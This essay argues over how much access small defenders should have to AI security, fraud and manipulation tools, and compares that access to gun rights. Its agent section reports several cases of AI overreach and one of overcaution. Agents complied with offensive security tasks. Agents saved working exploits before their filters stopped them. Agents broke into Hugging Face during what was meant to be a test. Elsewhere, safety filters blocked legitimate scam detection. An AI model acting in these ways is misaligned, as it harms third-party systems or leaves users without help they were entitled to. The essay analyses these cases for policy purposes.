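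If the volunteer still wants proof, the model can provide the crashing file. A hosted service could instead run the test itself on a copy of the code and report only whether the program crashed. The volunteer would learn what they need to know. An attacker using the same service would also learn that the flaw is real, but would not receive a file to build on.

Some services could also limit riskier help to the user's own code, for example by requiring users to sign in with an account that has permission to change the project. Such an account is better evidence than a claim in the prompt, but a maintainer of the unpacking program can still use an exploit against everyone who has installed the program.

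Asking about scope is useful even though people can lie. A model might ask which version the volunteer wants to test, on whose computer, and what result would settle the question. An honest user can usually answer easily, and the answers often show that a less dangerous file would be enough. They also give the company a record to compare with later requests. If a user says they are testing a spare laptop and later asks how to reach a list of internet addresses, the model has a good reason to stop helping.

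Referring the user to verification makes sense when only a dangerous answer would help and the user can wait. Anthropic aims to review individual applications in two days, which is fine for a volunteer with a private bug report but far too slow for a clinic whose files an intruder is encrypting. The model should still give whatever safe help it can, such as explaining how to disconnect the affected machines and preserve the logs.

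A model that gives a partial answer must say what it leaves out. If it knowingly wrote a file that would not trigger the flaw, without saying so, the volunteer might conclude that the report was false and leave thousands of users exposed. A plain refusal would be safer. Vague advice is not much better than a refusal, and Campbell and colleagues counted generic guidance without actionable detail as a kind of refusal. To be useful, the model should give the volunteer something they can act on and say that it hasn't included a working exploit.

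A filter that stops the whole request prevents the model from offering even an explanation or a patch. Switching to a weaker model is better if that model can do the safe part, but the user gets a worse explanation. A company could instead send the request back to the stronger model and tell it to leave out the dangerous part, but the company would then have to check that the model had done so.

### When the model also acts

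An agent can make changes itself, which leaves people less opportunity to notice a mistake. Linder and colleagues give the example of a request to update a hospital's backup power system. Most of it looks like routine maintenance, but one line would make the system delay emergency power unless the user's account is still active. If a model only drafted the change, an engineer might notice that line before applying the update. An agent with access to the system could apply the update itself and put patients' lives at risk within seconds. Linder and colleagues therefore suggest that companies might let a model help with some tasks but not execute them.

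Agents have also worked on systems they should have left alone. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) tested eight models from American companies on 20 offensive security challenges, with five attempts at each. Six models refused at most 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. Only 18 of the 800 attempts showed the behavior the researchers wanted. These models are about a year old, and the companies have since added much stronger filters, but the result shows that a low refusal rate is not always good.

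Unnecessary refusals can also do more damage to an agent's work than to a person's. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can reword a refused request, while an agent responding to a break-in may fail silently and report that it has finished. They also worry that the usual instructions for such an agent, which state that it has permission to analyze threats, could trigger more refusals. They didn't test this with agents.

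The timing of a block matters too. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens on tasks in *CyberDualEval* before its filter stopped it, so a defender could lose a lot of work. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 or GPT‑5.6 Terra, the agent had saved a working proof or exploit in its workspace before the refusal, so the block didn't keep the dangerous result from the user. GPT‑6 Astra's refusals were almost always immediate, which avoids both problems but gives the system less information about what the user is doing.

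*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong tool for agents, because it can only allow or block a whole action. It proposes that an agent's action should do what the user intends, stay within the authority the user has granted, and not be controlled by anyone else, such as an attacker who hides instructions in a web page. An agent that refuses a legitimate task fails the first condition.

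Suppose the clinic wants an agent to find out whether an intruder could get from its public website to its patient records. The clinic's consultant could give the agent an account that works only on the web server and on a copy of the database filled with invented patients. A firewall could block every other address, and the consultant could require the agent to get their approval before changing anything. These limits hold even if the model misunderstands the task or someone tricks it.

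These limits don't prove that the clinic agreed to the test, since a thief with a stolen password could set them up too. The cloud storage request that Linder and colleagues describe also came with working credentials. A provider might therefore let an unverified user's agent attack only a copy of the clinic's system that runs on the provider's own computers. That would rule out some realistic tests, but the agent could still find many of the clinic's mistakes if the copy included the clinic's real settings.

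Two rules in the October Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes them, would help here. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. It should also not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Both rules matter especially for security agents, because they often work in test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a test. An agent checking the clinic's copied database should stop if it finds a connection to the real one and tell the consultant, who would want to know about it.

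## Does the case extend to fraud and manipulation?

The case for access extends only partly to fraud and manipulation, because AI companies withhold much less there. Anyone can ask a chatbot whether a message looks like a scam or whether a rumor is true. The remaining limits are mostly on access to information that banks, phone companies and platforms hold, and on a few uses that involve deceiving someone, such as writing realistic practice scams for staff.

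Suppose the clinic's bookkeeper gets an e-mail that appears to come from a regular supplier, giving new bank details and demanding $18,000 by the end of the day. A model can explain that a new account and a tight deadline are together a common sign of fraud, and suggest calling the supplier on the number in the clinic's own records. That advice would help the bookkeeper a lot while giving the sender almost no help with the fraud.

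### Asking a chatbot about a suspicious message

In September 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check for scams, according to OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams.

The ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables. A scammer can send one translated script to thousands of people, while each check protects one person or one office. In an operation probably based in Cambodia, criminals filled a WhatsApp group with a scripted conversation among half a dozen invented investors, all translated from Chinese in a single block. OpenAI also can't count the scammers it fails to notice, or the people who checked a message they would have ignored anyway.

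In a poll that OpenAI cites, older Americans were more likely than adults overall to worry about falling for a scam (78% compared with 68%) but less likely to have used AI to help spot one (16% compared with 36%). Nearly two thirds of the older group said they would probably use a free, simple tool. ChatGPT could already help them spot scams, so most of them lacked knowledge or confidence rather than permission. OpenAI responded by starting a training program with AARP, an organization for older Americans.

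### How often the models get it wrong

In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu and Butler (2026) tested four models on 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit. They pasted in the text and asked for a one-word verdict, as a hurried user might. GPT‑5 missed 18.8% of the scams, while Meta's open-weight LLaMA 3.3 missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations. A model its developer had tuned to detect fraud flagged 60.2% of the harmless ones, too many for practical use.

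The GPT‑5 service also refused to judge nearly 4% of the scam messages because of content such as profanity, so a scammer could sometimes avoid detection by swearing. All the models had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams, which open with a friendly text that is apparently meant for someone else and may contain nothing suspicious. Fake delivery and toll notices were much easier to detect because they follow templates.

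Newer models would probably do better, especially if they could explain their answer and ask what happened next. But the test was easy in other ways. People who post a message to a forum about scams usually suspect it already, and Reddit's users are mostly young, so scams aimed at older people may be missing. The harmless texts came from a collection of casual conversations made for Amazon's Alexa, so the 0.5% figure is weak evidence of how often a model would flag a genuine notice from the clinic's bank.

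*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a system for detecting scams that develop over weeks. After the first three messages, the system summarizes the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they seem to be, and sets a threat level. It reassesses the conversation every five messages, or every two if the threat is high. The system classified 97.8% of 278 conversations correctly, but it wrongly flagged 6.6% of harmless conversations that resembled scams.

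A model's false alarm rate matters more when it screens every message than when someone asks it about a suspicious one. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 messages a month, ten of them scams. An automatic filter that wrongly flags 6.6% of the harmless messages would raise about 65 false alarms, and the staff would soon ignore it. At 0.5%, it would raise about five. But if the bookkeeper checks only 20 suspicious messages, half of them scams, even the 6.6% rate produces less than one false alarm a month. A model can therefore be accurate enough to check suspicious messages long before it is accurate enough to screen all of them.

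Safety filters sometimes block efforts to detect fraud, too. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 recorded calls. The model was nearly perfect when it read transcripts and slightly worse when it listened, but content filters blocked some of the scam recordings. Security students met similar refusals when they asked about malware, though here a user can often avoid the problem by supplying a transcript. The sample is small, and the scores may be near-perfect partly because these calls were easy to tell apart.

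### Practice scams and fake victims

A checker helps only if someone thinks to use it, so many organizations also send their staff practice scams and explain afterward which signs they should have noticed. To train its bookkeeper this way, the clinic needs the same forged supplier e-mail that a criminal would use to defraud it. Practice scams are therefore as dual-use as the volunteer's exploit, although criminals can write a convincing e-mail much more easily than a working exploit.

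Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is ambiguous about such exercises. Its exception for authorized security tests covers breaking in through social engineering (tricking people into giving access), but its separate ban on generating phishing content doesn't repeat the exception. Anthropic applies the whole policy to approved customers too, so verification doesn't resolve the ambiguity. OpenAI's terms for approved security customers list social engineering as abuse, but allow some uses for real-world testing and "defensive readiness".

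A small organization is more likely to buy its exercises from a specialist. TechIntelPro reports that IRONSCALES, whose products include phishing simulations, was the first e-mail security company to join Anthropic's verification program. A company like this can limit misuse by sending exercises only to addresses the customer has proved it controls. The clinic would then get its training without anyone there handling a ready-made scam.

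Some anti-fraud training doesn't require deceiving the trainees. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) describes a simulation in which 144 older adults in China played a scammer's target, someone helping the target, or an onlooker. The experiment measured their awareness of fraud, which may not carry over to a real call months later. Still, a simulated scammer inside a labeled lesson gives criminals less to reuse than a finished scam e-mail does.

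Scambaiting requires more deception. A bot pretends to be an interested victim and keeps the scammer talking, which takes up time the scammer could spend on real targets. The system in *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) does this and also detects scams during the conversation. Anthropic's policy forbids fake personas that convince people they are talking to a human, and it makes no exception when those people are scammers.

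There is a good reason for a broad rule, since scammers also use AI to converse under a false identity. OpenAI found criminals pasting in messages from their targets and asking ChatGPT to reply as an invented investment expert. A bot that can pose convincingly as a victim could pose as that expert too. The bookkeeper gives up little under this rule, because hanging up is safer than baiting a scammer. A phone company or bank has more to gain from scambaiting, and an AI company could check such a firm's identity and purpose more easily than an individual's.

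### What phone companies and banks know

Warnings can also come from the phone itself. According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a model on the phone listens during calls it has identified as possible scams and warns the user if it detects speech patterns common in fraud. The audio stays on the phone. The feature is off by default and, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, doesn't catch every scam.

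Access to these warnings depends mainly on a person's phone and country. Google offered the call feature on its own Pixel phones in twelve countries and extended it to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. Its text message warnings reached more than 20 countries, but the version better at recognizing slow romance and job scams required a recent flagship phone in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a further expansion in October that included ending some fraudulent calls automatically. Someone with an old phone may get none of these protections, and verifying their identity would not change that.

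In South Korea, the phone company KT has gone further. The Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition* reports that KT analyzed 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025 with 91.6% accuracy, and estimated that it had prevented 71 billion won (roughly $50 million) in losses. The accuracy figure is less informative than it sounds. Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* explains that an earlier figure of 90.3% covered 1,528 calls that the system had flagged and KT could verify.

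If KT calculated the newer figure the same way, about one flagged call in twelve was harmless. In that case, neither figure would measure how many scams the system missed or what share of ordinary calls it flagged. KT admitted to false alarms on normal calls about bills and payments, a kind of call that a test using casual conversations leaves out.

KT's system also relies on information that no chatbot has. South Korea's National Forensic Service spent about ten months preparing recordings of known phone scammers so the system could recognize their voices. KT also agreed with the country's banking federation to link its alerts to the banks' fraud systems, so a bank can watch an account or block a withdrawal after a suspicious call. A model reading the bookkeeper's e-mail can't determine whether others have reported the new account, but the bank that holds the account may know.

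Sharing such information seems to help. Digital Today reports that police blocked 9,822 suspicious numbers on KT's network, and that phishing reports to police fell 25% between two six-week periods, from 10,496 to 7,843. That comparison has no control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Labeled scam data is also valuable for training models. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models recognized scam scenarios with 97% and 87% accuracy, while models trained on such data reached 99%.

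Researchers and the public see much less. Lu and Butler turned to Reddit because privacy rules, encryption and regulation keep message data out of reach. They also searched VirusTotal, a free service that checks links with many antivirus programs, for 31,288 links from scam messages. Nobody had submitted 22,344 of them, and none of the programs had ever flagged 64% of the rest. Even a well-known tool that anyone can use helps little when the reports don't reach it.

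The bookkeeper only needs a yes or no about one account. The bank can give that answer without opening its records, which it has good reasons not to do. But a scammer could ask about their own account every morning and switch to another as soon as the answer changed.

### Should everyone have a deepfake detector?

Detectors of AI-made images, audio and video have the same problem. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) observes that detection becomes easier to evade as it becomes more accessible. Most people who encounter a fake can't check it if only a few journalists have a detector, but giving everyone a detector lets forgers test their work until it passes.

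Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes, and a forger makes 20 versions of a video. If each version has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the detector is public, the forger can test every version first and publish one that passes. The real chance would be lower because the versions would share many of the same traces, but if the detector gives a score instead of a verdict, the forger can see which changes are working. People may then find a fake that passed more convincing than one that nobody could check.

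Leibowicz and colleagues consulted people from universities, technology platforms, media organizations and civil society, and concluded that there is no single best approach. Much depends on who the forger is. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate may never test it against a detector, while a well-funded propaganda group may build its own detector to test its fakes. Keeping a detector secret matters most against forgers between these extremes, who would use a free detector but wouldn't build one.

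Google at first restricted who could check for its AI watermark, then opened the check to the public. SynthID, introduced in 2023, adds an imperceptible watermark to images, video, audio and text from Google's AI models. Google's *SynthID Detector* described the first detection portal, which had a waitlist for journalists, media professionals and researchers. *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* later announced that anyone could upload an image and ask whether Google's AI had made or edited it. Google then added videos of up to 90 seconds, in every country and language the Gemini app supports.

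*Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google extended the checks to Search and its Chrome browser in May 2026. By then, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI was also adopting SynthID, along with Content Credentials, a standard for attaching a record of how someone made a file. The record holds more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Organizations wanting to build the detector into their own products still have to register for early access.

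Opening a watermark checker is less risky than opening a general deepfake detector. The checker looks only for a signal that cooperating companies add, so a forger can avoid it by using a different generator and has little need to test fakes against it. For the same reason, it protects people less. Android Authority called this a grave problem when few companies used SynthID, and OpenAI's adoption only partly solves it. A photo without a watermark may still be fake, and a photo with one may show a real scene if someone used Google's AI for a minor edit.

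A general detector has to recognize traces that AI generation leaves unintentionally, often in a low-quality copy. WITNESS, an organization that helps people use video to defend human rights, finds that these tools work worst where people most need them. WITNESS (2021) called for fairer access after meetings in the United States, Brazil, sub-Saharan Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. Its later report, *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), finds that detectors often underperform in real use, partly because they don't suit the local context or explain their results.

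Free access alone would not fix that. A fact-checker with a compressed recording of a politician's voice needs to know whether the detector works on that language and that kind of file, and why it classified the recording as real or fake. Detectors are scored on accuracy and speed, but anlen (2024) points out that these scores don't capture this. Since March 2023, WITNESS has run the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts. Its partners still report a lack of timely and reliable tools, according to Tech Policy Press. A fake can cause harm before anyone has finished checking it.

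Expert help also avoids much of the dilemma, because a forger can't easily send an analyst 20 versions of the same video. But analysts can handle far fewer files than software can, so they are better suited to checking a disputed recording before an election than a call to the bookkeeper from someone who sounds like the clinic director. The bookkeeper's best defense against such a call is to hang up and call the director back.

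### Models that correct beliefs and models that mislead

AI can also help people after someone has tried to manipulate their beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that personalized conversations with an AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The effect remained when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, instructed the AI to inform instead of persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. They concluded that the effect comes mostly from relevant, well-reasoned evidence.

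That result is encouraging because the method works when its purpose is disclosed. A tool that had to hide its purpose would be hard to distinguish from the manipulation it was supposed to counter.

New rumors are harder to correct because nobody has investigated them yet and the model's training data contains no rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested the approach immediately after major events, when people are still forming their opinions. A model then has to rely on the available reports and on gaps in the theory's reasoning, so a mistake in early reporting could lead it to confidently dispute something true.

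*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. In four studies, people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to a model that argued for or against it. Choosing undecided people makes the comparison fair, because committed believers and skeptics differ in many other ways. Afterward, the model corrected its false claims in a second conversation with everyone it had deceived.

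Persuasion is therefore much more dual-use than checking a message for signs of fraud. The two models in those studies differed mainly in their instructions, so what matters most to the person in the conversation is who wrote them. If the bookkeeper asks a chatbot for the evidence against a rumor, they choose the question and can also put it to another company's model. If they talk to a persuasive bot on a stranger's website, the stranger has decided what it should make them believe.

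Companies restrict harmful uses of this skill for everyone. Anthropic's policy forbids spreading conspiratorial narratives and building products that distort people's behavior through manipulative or deceptive techniques, but anyone can still ask for counterevidence. These restrictions take almost nothing away from ordinary users, though they could hinder a teacher who wants to show a class how a manipulative chatbot works, or researchers who want to repeat the four studies.

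The larger obstacle is that people seldom look for evidence against what they believe. Researchers recruited the participants in these trials, but a committed believer at home may never start such a conversation. Someone could show the tool to people who didn't ask for it, for example on a social network, but would also be choosing which beliefs it is used to challenge. That is a reason to prefer several competing tools that people can choose between over a single official one.

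### The three fields compared

The table compares fraud and manipulation with cyber defense. Manipulation here includes both fake media and persuasion.

| | Cyber defense | Fraud | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dual-use | From slight (patching) to extreme (exploit chains) | Slight for judging a message; high for practice scams and fake personas | Moderate for detectors, since forgers can test against them; high for persuasion |
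| What is restricted | Exploit writing, tests of live systems, some of the strongest models | Reports about suspicious accounts and numbers; practice scams; scambaiting; some phone features | Early access to some detectors; deceptive persuasion |
| By whom | AI companies and sometimes governments | Banks, phone companies, platforms and phone makers; AI companies for deceptive content | AI companies and makers of detectors |
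| What a claim would ask for | Fewer blocks, help with repairs, fair decisions on access | Answers based on shared data, warnings on ordinary phones, a way to contest mistakes | Detectors that work in more languages, expert help, honesty about a model's instructions to persuade |

A claim to non-interference is easy to satisfy for most help against fraud and manipulation, because AI companies already allow people to ask for it, apart from occasional mistakes by their filters. Refusing to tell the bookkeeper whether an e-mail looked suspicious would be hard to justify, since the benefit to honest users would far outweigh the harm from malicious ones. Someone would have to provide the help that people still lack, and for fraud that is often a bank or phone company. For example, an AI company can't tell the bookkeeper who opened an account at a bank.

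Better protection against fraud also creates claims for people who never asked for that protection. The volunteer knows when a company refuses to provide an exploit and can object, but KT's system may wrongly flag the number of someone who has never heard of it. Police and phone companies in South Korea block suspected numbers at once and suspend the service if nobody objects within seven days. A clinic that contacts patients by phone about unpaid bills could lose its line this way, and would need someone to restore it the same day.

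## Do people have a right to the means of digital self-defense?

People have a good moral case for being left alone when they defend their own systems with tools they already have. The case that an AI company must give them defensive tools is weaker and depends partly on whether the company helped create the danger. Philosophers have argued about a similar question about guns for decades, because many gun owners believe that a right of self-defense is worth little without the means to exercise it.

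### The argument from self-defense

Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, gives the best-known version of the argument for guns. Adapted to AI, it runs as follows:

1. People have an important right to defend themselves against attack.
2. Depriving someone of an effective means of defense seriously violates that right.
3. A strong AI model is an effective means of defense against digital attacks.
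4. Therefore, depriving someone of such a model seriously violates their right, unless there is a strong enough reason to do it.

Huemer imagines a killer breaking into a house. The victim reaches for a gun beside the bed, but another person in the house grabs it and runs away, and the killer stabs the victim to death. The person who took the gun injured nobody, but taking it seems almost as bad as murder. Huemer thinks a government that confiscates guns does something similar to the people who later need them, even if it can't know who they will be. He doesn't consider the right to own a gun absolute, but he argues that the harms of gun ownership would have to be many times greater than its benefits to justify a ban.

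McMahan, in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, replies that self-defense matters because it keeps people safe, so the basic right is to security. Prisoners live among violent people and aren't allowed guns, but they are safer when only the guards are armed than if everyone were. A gun ban that makes people more secure therefore doesn't violate their rights. McMahan thinks the fair comparison for such a ban is someone who disarms both the killer and the victim, and then protects the victim.

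But a ban can make people safer on average and still put some of them in more danger. *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* (Huemer, 2016) gives the example of a woman who needs a gun to defend herself against her violent, estranged husband, even if he doesn't have one, because he is much stronger than she is.

Crummett and Swenson, in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, accept this point but argue that it matters what the government can know. They borrow a thought experiment in which six people are each locked inside a suitcase. Five are on tracks with trolleys heading toward them and one is safe on a footbridge, but nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the footbridge would stop the trolleys, killing the person inside but saving the other five. Crummett and Swenson conclude that pushing it doesn't violate anyone's right to security because,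 as far as anyone can tell, it raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that restricting a model prevents 15 break-ins a year among 1,000 clinics but causes five at clinics that would have used it to fix their websites. The restriction probably fails Huemer's test, because it prevents only three times as much harm as it causes. It passes Crummett and Swenson's test, because each clinic's risk falls by one percentage point and nobody can tell which five clinics it will harm.

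If the company could identify those five clinics, it should make an exception for them. Crummett and Swenson discuss the philosopher David DeGrazia's proposal to license handguns only to people who show a special need and pass a demanding safety course. They add that an applicant's word would be weak evidence of need, since many people would be mistaken or lie.

This is quite close to a trusted access program, and it gives a principled reason for checking applicants. But existing programs mostly check identity, and a passport doesn't show that a stranger has just reported a dangerous flaw in the software the volunteer maintains. On this argument, evidence of need should count for more than it does now.

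There is also a dispute about whether a right of self-defense exists at all. Cetty argues that we don't need to assume such a right to explain why it is wrong to interfere with someone's defense, and that this undermines the strong presumption against regulating guns.

### How a model differs from a gun

The person in Huemer's example takes a gun that the victim already has. An AI company that refuses to write an exploit takes nothing from the volunteer, who can still use other tools. McMahan points out that gun advocates typically say that the state may not deprive people of guns, not that it must provide them.

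Huemer's example is closer to the US order of June 2026, which cut people off from a model they were already using. The example would also fit a law against running open-weight models at home. A classifier that blocks a paying customer is somewhere in between.

Defensive software can also work without injuring anyone. LaFollette (2000), who favors stricter gun control, calls guns "inherently dangerous" because their purpose is to cause or threaten harm. Cars kill many people too, but their designers try to make them safer. A patch resembles a gun much less than a car does. A finished exploit is more like a gun, although the volunteer only wants to run it against a spare laptop. LaFollette's reason for regulating guns therefore applies to exploits but hardly to patches, even when the same model writes both.

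If the volunteer fixes the unpacking program, everyone who installs the new version is safer. Gun advocates also claim that armed citizens deter crime against their neighbors, but researchers disagree about whether this happens, whereas no one disputes that a good patch protects the people who install it. A company that turns the volunteer away may also be leaving thousands of strangers exposed, and their right to security makes the volunteer's case stronger than a typical gun owner's.

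An exploit could also do more harm than a gun, because one person with an exploit for widely used software might be able to attack thousands of hospitals at once. LaFollette argues that when the potential harm is grave and widespread, even moderate evidence can justify restrictions. That is a good reason to restrict exploits for popular software more tightly than exploits for one clinic's booking page.

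### Third parties and protection by others

The people whom attackers might harm have rights as well. The case against giving small defenders the most dangerous tools is roughly this:

1. People have a right not to face serious danger because of choices they never agreed to.
2. Giving everyone a model that writes exploits would put many people in serious danger.
3. Others can protect small defenders in less dangerous ways.
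4. Therefore, small defenders have no right to use such a model themselves.

Huemer accepts that nobody may impose excessive risks on others, but argues that a normal gun owner imposes very little risk. LaFollette responds that a government has to judge a general rule, not one person's conduct. One drunk driver may get home without hurting anyone, but letting everyone drive drunk is certain to cause harm. Similarly, the volunteer endangers nobody by testing an exploit in private, but a company that gives exploits to anyone who claims to be a maintainer will certainly give some to criminals.

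This reasoning also counts against restrictions. Refusing every maintainer access will certainly leave some flaws unrepaired for longer, and some people will suffer as a result. Granting access and refusing it both harm people who can't be named in advance, so the fact that access has victims isn't enough to settle the matter.

Whether others can protect small defenders depends on the threat. Someone facing an armed attacker may have only seconds, but a maintainer who receives a private report usually has days or weeks, which is enough time for an engineer from another organization to confirm the flaw. Microsoft's fixes also protect the clinic, even if it can't use the model that helped find the flaws. In cases like these, protection by others may be better than having the tool, especially for people who wouldn't know how to use it.

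Sometimes, however, nobody helps. In 1972, Ruth Bunnell called the police in San Jose, California, to say that her estranged husband was on his way to kill her. They told her to call back when he arrived. He came 45 minutes later and stabbed her to death. A court dismissed a lawsuit against the city, ruling that the police had no duty to protect her in particular. Huemer cites several similar cases in which US courts held that the government owes protection to society in general but not to any one individual.

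These cases concern violence, but a clinic under attack by hackers is unlikely to be owed a stronger duty. The software's maker may not help either. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* observes that most old firmware, the software built into devices, is closed-source and no longer maintained, and that AI is making it easier to analyze without the source code. If a small water utility's controllers run such firmware, an attacker could find a flaw that no manufacturer would patch.

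McMahan's prison example works only if the guards do their job. If nobody will protect the utility, a restriction that also prevents it from examining its own controllers is much harder to justify. Huemer makes the same point about guns, arguing that if a government accepts no obligation to protect someone, it can't justly forbid them to protect themselves.

Even then, the utility's right is to security, and the model is only one way to get it. If the state paid for new controllers or a firewall for the old ones, the utility would have little left to complain about. Huemer's point also applies less directly to an AI company, which doesn't forbid the utility to defend itself and never promised to protect it. The company's position is different if it helped create the danger.

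### Do AI companies owe more because they create risk?

Most people think that someone who causes a danger has to do more about it than a passerby does. Applied to AI, the argument has two premises:

1. Anyone who creates a risk owes reasonable care to the people it endangers.
2. A company that builds a model capable of serious attacks creates such a risk.
3. Therefore, the company owes reasonable care to the people whom attackers might target with it.

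Tort law, which decides when people must pay for harm they cause, makes a similar distinction. Abraham and Kendrick (2023) explain that a driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian is liable, but a bystander who fails to rescue the pedestrian usually isn't. The clinic can demand something from an AI company if the company is like the driver, but if it is like the bystander, it doesn't owe the clinic the free credits it gives.

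The criminal who chooses to carry out the attack complicates the comparison. CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* reproduces a court opinion about a sexual assault at an apartment complex. The judges had to reconcile two rules. Landlords, like everyone else, must take reasonable care not to expose others to unreasonable risk, but private persons have no general duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes. A hospital that suffered an attack could cite the first rule against an AI company, which could cite the second in its defense.

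Under the continuing-risk rule, someone whose earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if they did nothing wrong. For example, a driver whose car stalls without warning must take reasonable steps to keep other drivers from hitting it. The rule covers only harms typical of the conduct, so someone who takes a friend to a basketball game has no duty under it if the friend falls down the stairs.

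A break-in is arguably a typical risk of a model that can break into well-protected systems. If a break-in shut down hospital equipment and injured patients, those injuries would count as physical harm, but stolen bank details would not. The rule would still be a weak basis for a lawsuit, because judges seldom use it even for more ordinary dangers and would have to extend it to cover AI. Engstrom's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, reports that 32 US jurisdictions have adopted the rule but that only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite it often.

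An AI company can also reply that restricting the model is a way of taking care. If criminals can't use Mythos, it does little to endanger the clinic. The protection isn't perfect. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. But a company's duty should be smaller when it keeps a dangerous model under control than when it doesn't.

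On this argument, Z.ai owes the clinic more than Anthropic does, even though Z.ai lets anyone, including the clinic, download its open-weight model GLM‑5.3. Z.ai does more than Anthropic to satisfy people who want access, but it also does more to arm attackers, and the clinic has nobody who could run the model.

Companies might also say that a rival would soon have built an equally dangerous model. That may reduce the difference each company makes, but speeding isn't harmless just because other drivers speed. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue that AI companies are responsible for defense because they create threats, but that they share this responsibility with other companies and the government. They note that the US government has cut the resources of CISA, its cybersecurity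 agency, and companies have filled the gap.

It is also unclear what form reasonable care should take. LaFollette proposes treating handguns like dynamite, whose owners must pay for any harm it causes, even if they were careful. If a thief steals a gun and kills someone with it, the owner would have to compensate the victim. Owners could buy insurance, and might be required to.

Under a similar rule, an AI company would have to compensate a hospital attacked by someone using a stolen account. This would help victims, but it would also give the company a strong reason to approve fewer people, because it would have to pay when an approved user caused harm but not when it refused the volunteer access and a flaw went unconfirmed. People who want wider access therefore have reason to be cautious about this kind of liability. The duty to take care supports repairs, monitoring and compensation much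 better than it supports giving people access to the model.

### Is selective access unfair?

Selective access may be unfair if it makes the people left out worse off. When some organizations become harder to attack, criminals may turn to those without access, who would then face more risk so that somebody else could be safer. They could reasonably ask for something in return.

How likely attackers are to shift to organizations without access depends on what the organizations with access do with it. When Microsoft repairs Windows, the repair also protects a clinic that uses Windows. But when a bank uses a restricted model to secure its own network, attackers may move on to a credit union that couldn't get the model. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without Mythos can't show whether this happened, because it tracked flaws in products and not attacks on the organizations that use them.

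The way a company decides who gets access can also be unfair. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) object that Anthropic alone chose which infrastructure to defend first, while the people its mistakes would harm "never had a say". They believe that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but argue that a private company shouldn't have made the choice by itself, even if it chose well.

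Schneier and Lie also worried that the first partners would overlook some kinds of software. Models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and the software of regional banks. An attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the missing expertise and use the model to find flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss. Schneier and Lie therefore recommended funded access for researchers and specialists in such fields, independent audits, and published figures on the models' performance. The companies have since admitted many more people, but the argument for including people who know neglected systems still applies.

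Treating people differently can be fair. Crummett and Swenson imagine two people under attack, each about to receive a gun that suits the other's situation better. Swapping the guns would raise each person's chance of survival from 25% to 75%. Giving both guns to one person would raise that person's chance to 90% but leave the other with 5%, which Crummett and Swenson think would be unfair.

Anthropic could justify giving Microsoft early access because Microsoft's repairs also protect people who have to wait for access. It is harder to justify letting a large bank test its own network while refusing a credit union with the same need and equally good safeguards. The credit union can fairly ask why. If Anthropic has too few staff to review small applicants, that explains the delay but doesn't make the credit union less deserving.

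### Concentrated defense and liberty

Some advocates of wider access worry more about who gains power than about who gets hacked. If a few companies or officials decide who may use the best defenses, everyone else depends on their goodwill. Those in control could deny protection to a critic or a rival, or demand something in exchange for it. On this view, a free society should avoid giving anyone that much unchecked power, so defensive capabilities should be widely available.

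Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has developed this idea under the name d/acc, which *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and spread power instead of concentrating it. Buterin's models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Asia where people long lived largely outside the control of states. The opposite is a medieval castle, which protects villagers only as long as its lord lets them in.

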